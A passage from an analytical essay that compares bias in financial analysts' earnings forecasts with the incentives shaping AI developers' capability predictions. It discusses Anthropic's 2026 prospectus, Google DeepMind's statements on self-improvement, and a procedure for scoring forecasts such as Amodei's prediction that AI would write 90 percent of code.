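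The state of the economy probably explains a good part of the early optimism. The walk-down in GDP forecasts that Patatoukas and colleagues found also appears in the projections of the Federal Reserve's own staff, who have no need to please company managers. The researchers' explanation is that recessions arrive suddenly while recoveries are gradual, so forecasters miss a coming recession and cut their forecasts as it becomes obvious. The errors were nearly twice as large in downturns as in upturns, so a few recessions can make forecasters look optimistic on average even if they do well in ordinary years. Changes in GDP forecasts accounted for nearly half of the variation over time in revisions to total company earnings. The walk-down in earnings was also about twice as large in industries that depend heavily on the economic cycle as in those that don't. But unforeseen recessions don't explain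 why the last forecast would be too low.

Another possibility is that only optimists choose to forecast. Hong and Kubik cite McNichols and O'Brien (1997) for this explanation, who studied how analysts select the companies they cover. If analysts prefer to cover companies they think well of, the average published forecast can be too high even if every one is honest. Following each analyst separately, as Jensen and colleagues did, removes the effect of more pessimistic analysts joining later, but it can't show what people who never published thought. Selection also doesn't easily explain forecasts that end too low, unless the optimists stop forecasting towards the end.

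#### When errors in one direction cost more

A forecaster may also skew an estimate because one kind of mistake is worse than the other, which economists call asymmetric loss. For example, someone with a train to catch allows more time for the journey than it usually takes, even though they gain nothing from anyone believing the estimate.

In a simple version, the forecaster's penalty is α for each cent the forecast is too low and 1 − α for each cent it is too high. Raising the forecast by a cent reduces the penalty by α if earnings turn out higher than the forecast, and increases it by 1 − α if they turn out lower. The expected reduction and increase are equal when the probability that earnings fall below the forecast is α. If both kinds of error are penalized equally, α is 0.5 and the best forecast is the median. If a forecast that is too high is penalized three times as heavily as one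 that is too low, α is 0.25, and the best forecast is one the company has a 75 percent chance of beating.

Forecasts can look biased even in the symmetric case. If a few disastrous results pull average earnings below the median, an analyst who always forecasts the median will be too optimistic on average. Gu and Wu (2003) used this kind of argument to explain analysts' apparent optimism, and it might account for some of the gap between the mean and median errors in the walk-down.

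*On the Term Structure of Loss Preference Asymmetry in Earnings Forecasts* (Christodoulakis, Lee and colleagues, 2007) estimated α for American companies between 1983 and 2006, using 1,734 companies for forecasts one quarter ahead and 791 for forecasts four quarters ahead. On average, α was below 0.5 at one quarter, about 0.5 at two, and above 0.5 at three and four. Analysts behaved as if excessive optimism was the worse mistake one quarter ahead and excessive pessimism was the worse mistake three or four quarters ahead.

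However, Christodoulakis and colleagues inferred the asymmetry in analysts' losses from the forecast errors themselves. An analyst who is too low three times out of four will get an α of roughly 0.25 whether the cause is asymmetric loss, pressure from managers or a run of good luck for the companies. The researchers also tested whether the forecasts were optimal given the estimated asymmetry. The forecasts failed more often at longer horizons, so even if asymmetric loss can explain the late caution, it leaves some of the early optimism unexplained.

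#### Overreacting to distant news

Forecasters may also react differently to news about the near and distant future. In *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, Halperin and Mazlish (2025) used surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries, going back as far as 1989. The surveys cover inflation and the growth of GDP, consumption and investment, at horizons from the current year to ten years ahead.

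The main test was whether forecasters who had just raised a forecast tended to have raised it too much or too little. They changed their forecasts too little at horizons of up to a year and too much from two years onwards. The overreaction grew with the horizon, and was more than twice as strong for forecasts six to ten years ahead as for those five years ahead. The pattern held in both rich and emerging economies.

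If forecasters overreact to news in their distant forecasts and underreact in their near ones, good news would make them too optimistic about the distant future and too pessimistic about the near one, even without any incentive to be. Bad news would make them too pessimistic about the distant future and too optimistic about the near one.

Halperin and Mazlish also standardised the forecasts to try to remove any constant optimism or pessimism, so their results describe how forecasters respond to news, not whether they are optimistic overall. That suggests a way to tell overreaction from incentives, since a bias caused by incentives should persist after bad news, while overreaction should make forecasts too pessimistic. The test needs a period with enough bad news, because in a field where most of the news has been good for years, both explanations would produce much the same bias.

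### Do audiences see through it?

The bias can persist even when everyone knows about it. Suppose investors know that analysts add four cents to their distant forecasts, and so subtract four cents from whatever they read. An analyst who reports her honest estimate will then look four cents gloomier than she is. If she still gains from making the company look good, she should add the four cents too, even though it fools nobody.

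Only some investors seem to correct for bias. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?*, studied how investors traded after analysts' recommendations, which lean heavily towards "buy". Large investors treated a "buy" as neutral and sold after a "hold", while small investors took both at face value. The study covers recommendations rather than earnings forecasts, but analysts have a similar incentive to please companies in both.

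Clients can correct for an analyst who is always 3 cents too low by adding 3 cents, so that analyst can be more useful than one who is sometimes 2 cents too high and sometimes 2 cents too low. *Analyst Forecast Consistency* found that consistent analysts were less likely to be demoted, and that analysts deliberately forecast low to become more consistent. Analysts benefited more from both consistency and low forecasts where institutional investors, such as pension and mutual funds, were more prominent. But *Why Do Analysts Issue Long-Term Earnings Growth Forecasts?* found that analysts were less likely to issue long-term growth forecasts to please managers when institutions owned more of the company. Expert readers may therefore discourage flattering long-term forecasts while rewarding cautious forecasts of the next result.

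Paying clients can also get the good news elsewhere in the analyst's report. *Stock analysts accentuate the negative so firms can achieve more positives* (Finder, 2019) describes a study of 8,860 analysts by Berger, Ham and Kaplan. The analysts cut their current-quarter forecasts more often than they raised them (19.5 versus 13 percent), but they raised share-price targets and forecasts for later periods more often than they cut them (11.2 versus 9.3 percent). Analysts with good news often left the current forecast alone and instead raised the price target or wrote that the company would probably beat the forecast. People who see only the published forecasts get a number that is too low.

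Companies narrowly beat analysts' earnings forecasts much more often than they narrowly miss them, and most researchers had blamed this on managers adjusting the accounts. *Are Analyst Forecast Errors Really Kinky?* (Barth, Landsman and colleagues, 2024) attributes about 66 percent of the difference to analysts who revise their earnings forecasts too little while changing the price target or recommendation in the same report.

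Bartov and colleagues found that the stock market as a whole corrected only slightly for managed expectations. The reward for beating a forecast was a little smaller when analysts had first cut the forecast from too high to beatable, though the researchers warn that their method of spotting managed forecasts may be too weak to show the full discount. Companies that had beaten their forecasts in at least three-quarters of all quarters received a larger reward than others, even though investors had good reason to expect them to do it again.

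There is some evidence that investors partly correct for optimism in distant forecasts. Researchers who compared analysts' forecasts at several horizons between 1985 and 2018 found that analysts gave too much weight to their long-range information and too little to what they knew about the coming quarter. By reweighting the analysts' own numbers, the researchers could predict over 10 percent of the variation in the errors of current-year forecasts. Share prices also tracked surprises more closely when the researchers measured those surprises against the corrected forecasts instead of the published ones, which suggests that investors were already discounting some of the distant optimism.

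## What do AI developers gain or lose by what they predict?

AI developers need investors, chip suppliers, recruits, customers and governments, who all have to judge now how capable AI will be in a few years. A developer can influence them by predicting that AI will be very capable. Making a similar prediction about next month's product is riskier, because customers will soon be able to try it.

### What distant claims bring in

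The most obvious gain is money. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that venture capitalists fund companies with no immediate profit because they might grow enormously, and encourage founders to overpromise. The main example is OpenAI, which raised up to $40 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $300 billion, explicitly to fund AGI research. In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, according to Fortune (2026).

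Anthropic's investors were paying partly for existing revenue, which was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the company's share prospectus by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026). At that rate, annual revenue would be about $67 billion. The valuation was roughly 15 times that, which makes sense only if Anthropic keeps growing fast.

Developers also have to reserve computing power long before they need it. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, or about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Suppliers and lenders will build and finance that capacity only if they expect enough demand for it, and a forecast of far more capable AI helps to persuade them. The commitments are also some evidence that Anthropic believes its own forecasts, since it would be in serious trouble if the demand never came.

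Predictions about distant capabilities help with recruiting because leading researchers can choose between several rich employers, and many want to work on something historic. When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs to his staff in June 2025, he wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and listed researchers Meta had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta was also offering them a great deal of money, so the prospect of building superintelligence was not their only reason to join.

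Customers who build their business around one company's models want a supplier that will still be ahead in three years. In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and that AI agents might join the workforce that year. Later that month, OpenAI began selling Operator, an agent that could use a web browser for subscribers.

Predictions can influence policy too. If AGI is coming soon and China might build it first, governments have a reason to help American developers build data centres quickly. Belsunces Gonçalves gives the example of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project endorsed by President Trump, which its backers justified by the need to stay competitive.

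### The "deep hype" thesis

Belsunces Gonçalves combines these incentives into a thesis about "deep hype", meaning promises to transform civilisation at some undefined date. Nobody can check these promises in the present, so they can attract attention and investment for much longer than ordinary hype, which surrounds a particular product or breakthrough and fades when it disappoints.

According to the paper, uncertainty about AGI is useful to developers. A vague definition lets investors with different hopes back the same company. A vague date makes AGI seem close enough to need money now, but too far away for anyone to hold the developer to account. The paper identifies nine uncertainties. Four concern AGI itself (what it is, what it is for, when it will arrive and how it will make money), and five concern its consequences for governance, the economy, geopolitics, ethics and human survival.

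In September 2024, for example, Altman suggested that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. If "a few" means two to four, that would be between early 2030 and late 2035, though he added that it might take longer.

The thesis is a reading of statements and documents, not a measurement, and Belsunces Gonçalves calls the paper theoretical. It claims that developers' shifting timelines "often reflect funding cycles", but does not compare the dates of predictions with the dates of funding rounds. One of its own examples points the other way. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028 in 2011, and he was still giving the same date in 2023, long after Google had bought his company. (The paper also gets a sequence of events wrong, placing an open letter that called for a pause in AI training six days after Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023. The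 letter came out almost two months before it.)

The argument also assumes that AGI is not technically feasible. That assumption looks much weaker in late 2026, when AI models do a growing share of their developers' research. If developers do build AGI, their promises to build it were not hype. Belsunces Gonçalves also counts both hopes and fears about AGI as hype, so there is little a developer could say about it that would count against the thesis.

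A more testable version is that developers prefer vague, distant predictions to dated, near-term ones, though they make both. Amodei's prediction about AI-written code could be checked within six months, and OpenAI set a deadline less than a year away for building an AI research intern.

### Why caution can pay close to a launch

Customers judge a new model partly by what they expected. About two weeks after writing that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, Altman told his followers on X that the company would not deploy AGI the next month, and asked them to "cut your expectations 100x". High expectations can make a strong result look poor. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose 45 percent from the previous quarter, but Mowshowitz described this as "not good growth", and traders on prediction markets marked the company down by about 4 percent.

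Contracts can give a careless claim legal consequences. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, which the two companies reportedly defined as a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, at Microsoft's expense, so the contract did not reward only caution. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any such declaration.

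Developers also keep quiet because competitors could use what they disclose. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The same worry is a reason to say little about an unreleased model. This silence can leave outsiders expecting less than the developer does, even if the developer has made no pessimistic forecast.

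Regulators give developers a reason to play down a dangerous capability, since admitting to one could delay a release, but the law can also penalise them for doing so. California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic has been fairly open about its models' dangerous capabilities. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), it told investors that its best models could already give meaningful help to people developing chemical or biological weapons, and that it expected future models to do so too.

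Promising a product that arrives late can lead to lawsuits. In June 2024 Apple showed a more personal version of its assistant Siri, then advertised it with a new iPhone. In March 2025 it postponed the main features. Customers sued for false advertising that same month, and shareholders sued in June. Neither group would have had a case if Apple had taken just as long without promising the features.

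### Does alarm cost developers money or make it?

A developer who warns that superintelligence is two years away predicts as much capability as one who promises it in two years, but the warning may do the developer more harm, because it can lead to regulation or frighten off customers.

Anthropic's prospectus lists among its risks that the company's stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes an Axios report that the company has no plans to change its behaviour. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the passage doesn't show that Anthropic thought a backlash was likely.

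But Anthropic was already in a damaging dispute with the government. In February 2026 Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, after it refused to let its models be used for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and courts have so far disagreed about whether that was legal. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warns of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends. Because the dispute was about what customers may do with the models, not about forecasts, it is better evidence that safety commitments can hurt a developer's business than that warnings can.

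Investors do not seem to have minded the warnings much. In September 2026, during a surge of public alarm about AI, *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* (Primack, 2026) reported from several sources that Anthropic would probably still go public that year. The company filed its prospectus six weeks later.

Critics go further and say that alarm is good for business, because warning that a product might end the world makes the product sound powerful and the person giving the warning sound responsible. Belsunces Gonçalves borrows the phrase "wishful worries" for imagined threats that distract from present ones, and thinks they help technology leaders justify keeping control of AI.

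Alarm can also lead to rules that are easier for large companies to comply with than for small ones. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that Anthropic opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 and later endorsed the much weaker SB 53. This is true but incomplete, because after the legislature amended SB 1047, Anthropic wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

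The argument resumed in November 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed laws that would require developers of frontier models to assess risks, submit to outside testing and host evaluators. The laws would also let the government block dangerous training runs and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself.

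Sacks's charge is plausible for some of these proposals. Anthropic already has evaluators inside the company, and a rich developer can afford risk assessments more easily than a newcomer. The waiting period is harder to explain this way. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's central business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. A compulsory wait would slow that plan. It would hurt Anthropic less if its rivals had to wait too, but a company that only wanted to hold back smaller competitors would be unlikely to choose a rule that applies to whoever has the strongest model.

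### Where the comparison with analysts breaks down

People check developers' claims on a similar schedule to analysts'. Customers can test a new model within hours, but nobody can test a prediction about 2035 for years, so the penalty for exaggerating rises as the date approaches, as in the small model of incentives above. Insiders also sell shares in both cases. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), some of the shares on offer belong to existing shareholders, who will keep the proceeds and so gain from a high price, as executives do when they sell after an earnings announcement.

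The reward for predicting too little is less clear. Company managers want analysts to publish earnings forecasts that the company can narrowly beat. There is no standard consensus forecast for a new AI model's abilities, so a developer can't benefit in the same way. A cautious prediction makes a launch less likely to disappoint, but a developer that is losing customers to a rival may prefer to boast that something better is only weeks away. Incentives close to a launch could therefore raise or lower predictions, and the hypothesis that developers understate near-term capabilities is right only if the incentives lower predictions on average.

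Developers also forecast their own work, and they can delay a model, release a smaller one, put more people on the project or choose the test used to judge it. An analyst who predicts earnings of $1.10 a share can't make the company earn that much, and even managers who forecast their own company's earnings have to report an audited figure.

Financial analysts who cover the same company are all expected to forecast its earnings. AI developers, by contrast, choose which events to predict and how precisely to word their predictions, and they can stop mentioning a prediction that is going badly. The predictions they make in public are therefore probably the ones that were useful or pleasant to make.

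Finally, AGI has no scheduled reporting date, as earnings do. If a developer said AGI was five years away and it still hasn't arrived in year six, the developer doesn't have to publish the miss. Once Anthropic is listed, it will have to report its revenue every quarter, but not how its models compare with what it predicted.

### What US law asks of a prospectus

A company often describes the same future to investors, regulators and newspapers, and differences between these accounts might show how incentives affect its predictions. But each setting also has different legal rules, which can change the wording even if nobody's beliefs change.

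Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In the prospectus, which is the main part of the statement, SEC rules require the company to describe the main risks of the investment and any trends it knows of that are reasonably likely to affect its results. The rules do not require a forecast of revenue or of AGI.

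If a company's registration statement misstates an important fact, or leaves out one that readers needed in order not to be misled, investors can sue the company under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 without proving that it meant to deceive them. Investors who sue over something said in an ordinary interview generally have to prove intent or recklessness.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives listed companies a safe harbour when they talk about the future. It protects a forward-looking statement from private lawsuits if meaningful warnings accompany it, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings. A company selling shares for the first time has no record of public reporting to help investors judge its forecasts, and it has a strong motive to make them optimistic.

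Companies can still legally include a forecast in such a prospectus, and courts may excuse one that comes with specific warnings. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company hides facts that undermine it. This gives companies a reason to use phrases such as "we believe" and to avoid exact dates and percentages.

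The law also restricts what a company says outside the prospectus, because the company may not offer shares before it files. When Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft, it used Rule 135, which permits a short notice with basic facts. It gave no price or number of shares and stated that the announcement was not an offer to sell securities. These rules do not stop an executive from writing about AI policy, but they give lawyers a reason to review such writing before it is published.

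### Anthropic's prospectus beside Amodei's own words

Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October 2026, a few weeks after Amodei argued in an essay for slowing the development of the most advanced models (PBS News, *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The table compares the filing with what Amodei has written or said elsewhere. The filing's words are taken from ABC News and Nolan, except in the last row, which gives Mowshowitz's reading of the filing.

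| Subject | Prospectus | Amodei elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | "If managed well", AI "could rapidly accelerate scientific innovation" and bring cures for major diseases "within reach" | Powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, or much later, and then fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 (*Machines of Loving Grace*, 2024) |
| Economic harm | AI "has the potential to concentrate power and wealth" | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years (interview with Axios, 2025) |
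| Catastrophe | Without safeguards, advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | The chance that AI destroys humanity is between 10 and 25 percent |
| Slowing down | Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, but other limits must apply to the whole industry | Laws should bind all frontier developers (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026) |

The prospectus and Amodei's essays largely agree on slowing down. In the other rows, the prospectus points in the same direction as the essays but leaves out their dates and numbers. This makes its passages harder to score, though not exactly more pessimistic about AI's capabilities. A company worried about section 11 would write them that way whatever its executives believed.

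Anthropic was bolder in one of its broadest claims. It wrote that it believes AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", with a greater impact than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors or the internet. Anthropic used "will" here, where the other passages use "could", but it was stating an opinion and gave no date. That makes the claim very hard for an investor to prove false in court and almost as hard for a forecaster to grade. Belsunces Gonçalves would call it deep hype, though Anthropic's founders may also sincerely believe it.

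Readers disagree about whether the filing emphasizes or downplays danger. Nolan calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company about to go public, and counts about 94 pages of them in the roughly 300-page filing. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot", mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound like a normal company. Nolan compares Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz compares the filing with Anthropic's earlier statements, so both can be right. Mowshowitz's comparison is more useful here because the speaker is roughly the same.

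The rules may also have made some warnings stronger. A company can lose a lot of money by leaving out a risk that later materialises, but little by including one that never does. For example, Anthropic's statement that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" would be a selling point in a product launch, but it appeared in a warning that misaligned models could undermine that work.

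Amodei probably has more freedom to alarm investors than most chief executives. After the offering, he and his six co-founders will together control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. Investors who dislike his essays can therefore sell their shares but can't easily vote him out. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly.

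### Google DeepMind's two accounts of self-improvement

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. A new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

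On 29 November the Financial Times published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had taken charge of Google DeepMind in August. He described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The Taiwanese journalist 羅 (2026), summarising the same interview in *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*, wrote only that the recent gains and faster releases were "related to" progress in self-improvement. "Major factor" is a paraphrase, so a contradiction that depends on those words is weakly supported.

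The two accounts could both be true. If each new improvement takes 30 percent more work than the last, and AI makes researchers 30 percent more productive, progress continues at the same speed and AI is still a major reason for it. Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks that autumn, but more frequent releases don't necessarily mean that capabilities are improving faster.

METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If these estimates are right, Google DeepMind's October report described a lab that was getting less out of AI than a rival was, and a company gains little by telling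 investors that.

The difference in emphasis fits the incentives. A report of steady progress reassures officials who fear that AI development will run out of control, while an interview in a financial newspaper is a chance to tell investors that Google is keeping up. Another, simpler explanation is that Kavukcuoglu had seen newer results than the October report covered. Google DeepMind could partly settle the question by republishing its capability index with the November models.

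## How can a public statement about AI be scored as a forecast?

Incentives can suggest which way developers' predictions are biased, but checking requires comparing the predictions with what happened. This is easy for analysts' earnings forecasts, but AI developers often make their predictions in conversation, so whoever scores those predictions has to decide what the developers meant.

The score for Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code depends on how the prediction is read. On 10 March 2025, at an event transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." Seven months later he called this "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that it was probably false. On other readings,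 the prediction was about a year too optimistic or can't be graded.

### A procedure that someone else could repeat

1. Decide which statements to collect before reading them. The rule might cover every statement by the chief executives and chief scientists of five named developers, in company posts, testimony and full interview transcripts from 2023 to 2025, that gives both an event and a date. Keep a list of rejected statements, with reasons.
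2. Record the speaker, the date, the exact words and the paragraph around them. Then fill in the event, the deadline and the stated confidence, leaving a blank where the speaker gave none. Note whether the statement is a prediction or a target, and whether it concerns AI in general, an unreleased model or a release date.
3. Write the resolution rule before looking at the outcome. It should name the quantity, the threshold and the source of the figures, and say what happens if nobody publishes them.
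4. Fix the horizon groups, for example up to three months, three to twelve months, one to three years, and longer.
5. Look up when the event happened. If the evidence shows only that it happened between two dates, keep both. If it hasn't happened, record the wait so far as a minimum.
6. Have a second person repeat steps 2, 3 and 5 independently, and publish the disagreements.

Step 3 is hard for old statements because the scorer usually knows the outcome. The next best option is to write several reasonable rules and report the result under each.

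The choice of rule matters more when terms are vague. In a large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even with a single definition, the framing of the question could move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The scorer should also decide in advance what period a phrase such as "in the coming months" covers, perhaps two to six months, and apply it to everyone.

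Amodei's deadline is fairly clear, since three to six months from 10 March 2025 is 10 June to 10 September. The end of that range is the natural deadline for judging his claim true or false, but the midpoint, 4.5 months, is a better guess at when he expected the predicted change to happen.

He gave no confidence for this prediction. His figure of "70 or 80 percent" in the same conversation was for a different one, that models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years. He also said that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of the code. "May" is compatible with either outcome, so the scorer should record that remark but leave it out of any average.

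### Which code?

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. He was answering a question about jobs and discussing programming in general, but he introduced the prediction with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic's own experience.

Redwood Research read the statement charitably, as a claim about Anthropic's code. Its rule covers work that human employees do or might otherwise have done, probably measured by the code they merge into shared codebases. The rule excludes synthetic training data and probably scripts that someone runs once. Redwood Research estimated that, by this rule, AI wrote about half of Anthropic's code in October 2025. With every useful script included, the share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50.

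Amodei's descriptions varied. In September 2025 he put the share at "70, 80, 90%". In October Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff asked him whether he meant 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic, and Amodei replied "on many teams", though "not uniformly". Many journalists reported only the 90 percent figure.

Two later figures help show when Claude's share of Anthropic's code first passed 90 percent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80 percent as of May. The company's prospectus later put its share of code contributions at more than 90 percent for September, according to Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*. If the two figures measure roughly the same thing, the share passed 90 percent between June and September 2026, 15 to 18 months after the prediction and 9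 to 12 months after its deadline.

The figures may not measure the same thing. Montoro points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a set of edits. Anthropic had explained in a footnote that its leaders' public estimates of 90 percent or more included scripts and experimental code, while the 80 percent figure covered only merged lines. If the prospectus used the broader count, the figure for merged code might still have been below 90 percent in September. The Decoder mixed the two up in its coverage of the June publication, putting over 90 percent in the headline and more than 80 percent in the article.

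The figure for May could also be too low. Anthropic can't trace every line to its author, and the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include some that ordinary software generated automatically. As an invented example, if Claude wrote 82 of every 100 merged lines and such software produced 10, Claude would have written 82 of the other 90, or 91 percent, and would already have crossed the threshold by May.

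For large firms, the figures are older and rougher. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, puts the share of code written by AI at about 25 percent at Google in late 2024 and roughly 30 percent at Microsoft in mid-2025. The Google figure predates the prediction, and the companies may have counted differently, but it is very unlikely that either reached 90 percent by September 2025. The size of the error is harder to establish. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, which could mean 55 percent or 95 percent.

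A column in The Information took the prediction to mean all code written anywhere, but nobody measures AI's share of that. In March 2026, a year after the prediction, the Daring Fireball blog post *Claim Chowder* (2026) guessed that AI might well be writing 90 percent of all new lines. Its author had saved the prediction expecting to laugh at it. If the guess is right, the prediction was at most six months too optimistic.

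That guess is plausible because AI agents can produce huge amounts of code cheaply, including code nobody would have paid a person to write. The blogger jessicata, who compiled *2025 in AI predictions*, thinks this makes the worldwide count uninteresting, since a short script can also print many lines. jessicata graded the prediction "False in the relevant sense" and suggested merged code at big technology companies as a better test.

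| Code that counts | Verdict on 10 September 2025 | When the share passed 90% | Signed error against the six-month deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code at Anthropic | False | Probably June to September 2026 | +9 to +12 months |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts | Arguable | Probably by June 2026 | 0 to +9 months |
| Merged code at large firms | False | Unknown | Positive, size unknown |
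| All code written anywhere | Probably false | Unknown, perhaps by March 2026 | Perhaps 0 to +6 months |

Counting merged code at Anthropic is the best of the four rules for measuring the error, because merged code is closest to what people mean by a programmer's output and figures exist for several dates. The rule still makes Amodei's prediction look more accurate than it was if he was talking about programmers in general. The prediction was not too cautious on any reading.

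### Measuring the error

If the predicted wait is the midpoint, 4.5 months, the signed error for merged code at Anthropic is +10.5 to +13.5 months. The ratio of actual to predicted wait is 3.3 to 4. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was optimistic, and below 1 means it was pessimistic.

The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n ratios, is the right way to average ratios of actual to predicted time. If one event takes twice as long as predicted and another takes half as long, the errors should cancel. The geometric mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1, while the ordinary average is 1.25.

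A forecast that gives a probability can also be scored by how much probability it gave to what happened. Redwood Research reads Amodei's range as implying about a 65 percent chance of success within six months, and so a 35 percent chance of failure. Someone who had put the chance of failure at 80 percent would have scored better by log₂(0.80 / 0.35), or about 1.2 bits, where one bit means giving twice as much probability to the actual outcome. Redwood Research's author, who had predicted the failure, guesses at a gain of a little over 1 bit. This score treats a failed forecast of 60 percent as a much smaller mistake than a failed forecast of 99 percent, whereas a list of hits and misses counts them equally.

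#### Fitting a line through many forecasts

Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, proposed regressing outcomes on forecasts. For predictions of dates, the equation is

actual wait = *a* + *b* × predicted wait

If the forecasts are unbiased at every horizon, *a* is about 0 and *b* is about 1. If developers understate near-term capabilities and overstate distant ones, *a* is negative and *b* is above 1, because short waits turn out shorter than predicted and long waits turn out longer.

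In the earlier invented example, the developer forecast 24 months for two events that took 28 and 26, and 4 months for two that took 1 and 2. The best-fitting line has *a* = −3.6 and *b* = 1.275, which implies that the developer is cautious when forecasting less than about 13 months ahead and optimistic when forecasting further ahead.

A scorer can also regress the signed error on the horizon:

signed error = *c* + *d* × horizon

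For predictions of dates, the second regression is equivalent to the first, because the horizon is the predicted wait. Subtracting the predicted wait from both sides of the first equation gives *c* = *a* and *d* = *b* − 1. In the example, *d* is 0.275, so each extra year of horizon adds 3.3 months of optimism. The two regressions differ when developers predict a quantity, such as a test score on a fixed date. In that case, the second is the direct test of horizon bias.

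Random errors in a developer's predicted dates can hide such a bias. With these errors, the earliest dates will tend to be too early and the latest too late, which lowers *b*.

#### Several forecasts of one event

Patton and Timmermann (2012), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, devised tests for forecasters who predict the same event repeatedly. They assume that forecasters want to minimise their squared errors and use all their information. If so, their average squared error should be at least as large for distant forecasts as for near ones. Their distant forecasts should also vary less from event to event, because they know less at that point about what will make each event unusual.

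Another test regresses the outcome on the first forecast and every later revision. Each should have a coefficient of 1. A coefficient of 0.5 on a revision would mean that a forecaster who moved a date by six months should typically have moved it by only three. A scorer can run some of these tests before the event happens by using the latest forecast in place of the outcome, which is useful for forecasts of AGI.

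Even a good forecaster's date for AGI can slip later almost every time, so repeated slips don't prove that a developer is too optimistic. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is equally likely to happen in year 1, 2 or 3, so her average date is year 2. If nothing happens in year 1, the average of the remaining dates is 2.5, and her forecast slips by half a year. If the event does happen in year 1, it arrives a year before her average date. Across the three equally likely cases these changes cancel, but someone who studies only events that haven't happened yet will see only the slips. A test for optimism therefore has to include events that arrived early.

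### Why errors in months make short forecasts look optimistic

Because a three-month forecast can be three months too pessimistic at most but years too optimistic, one long delay can outweigh several early arrivals.

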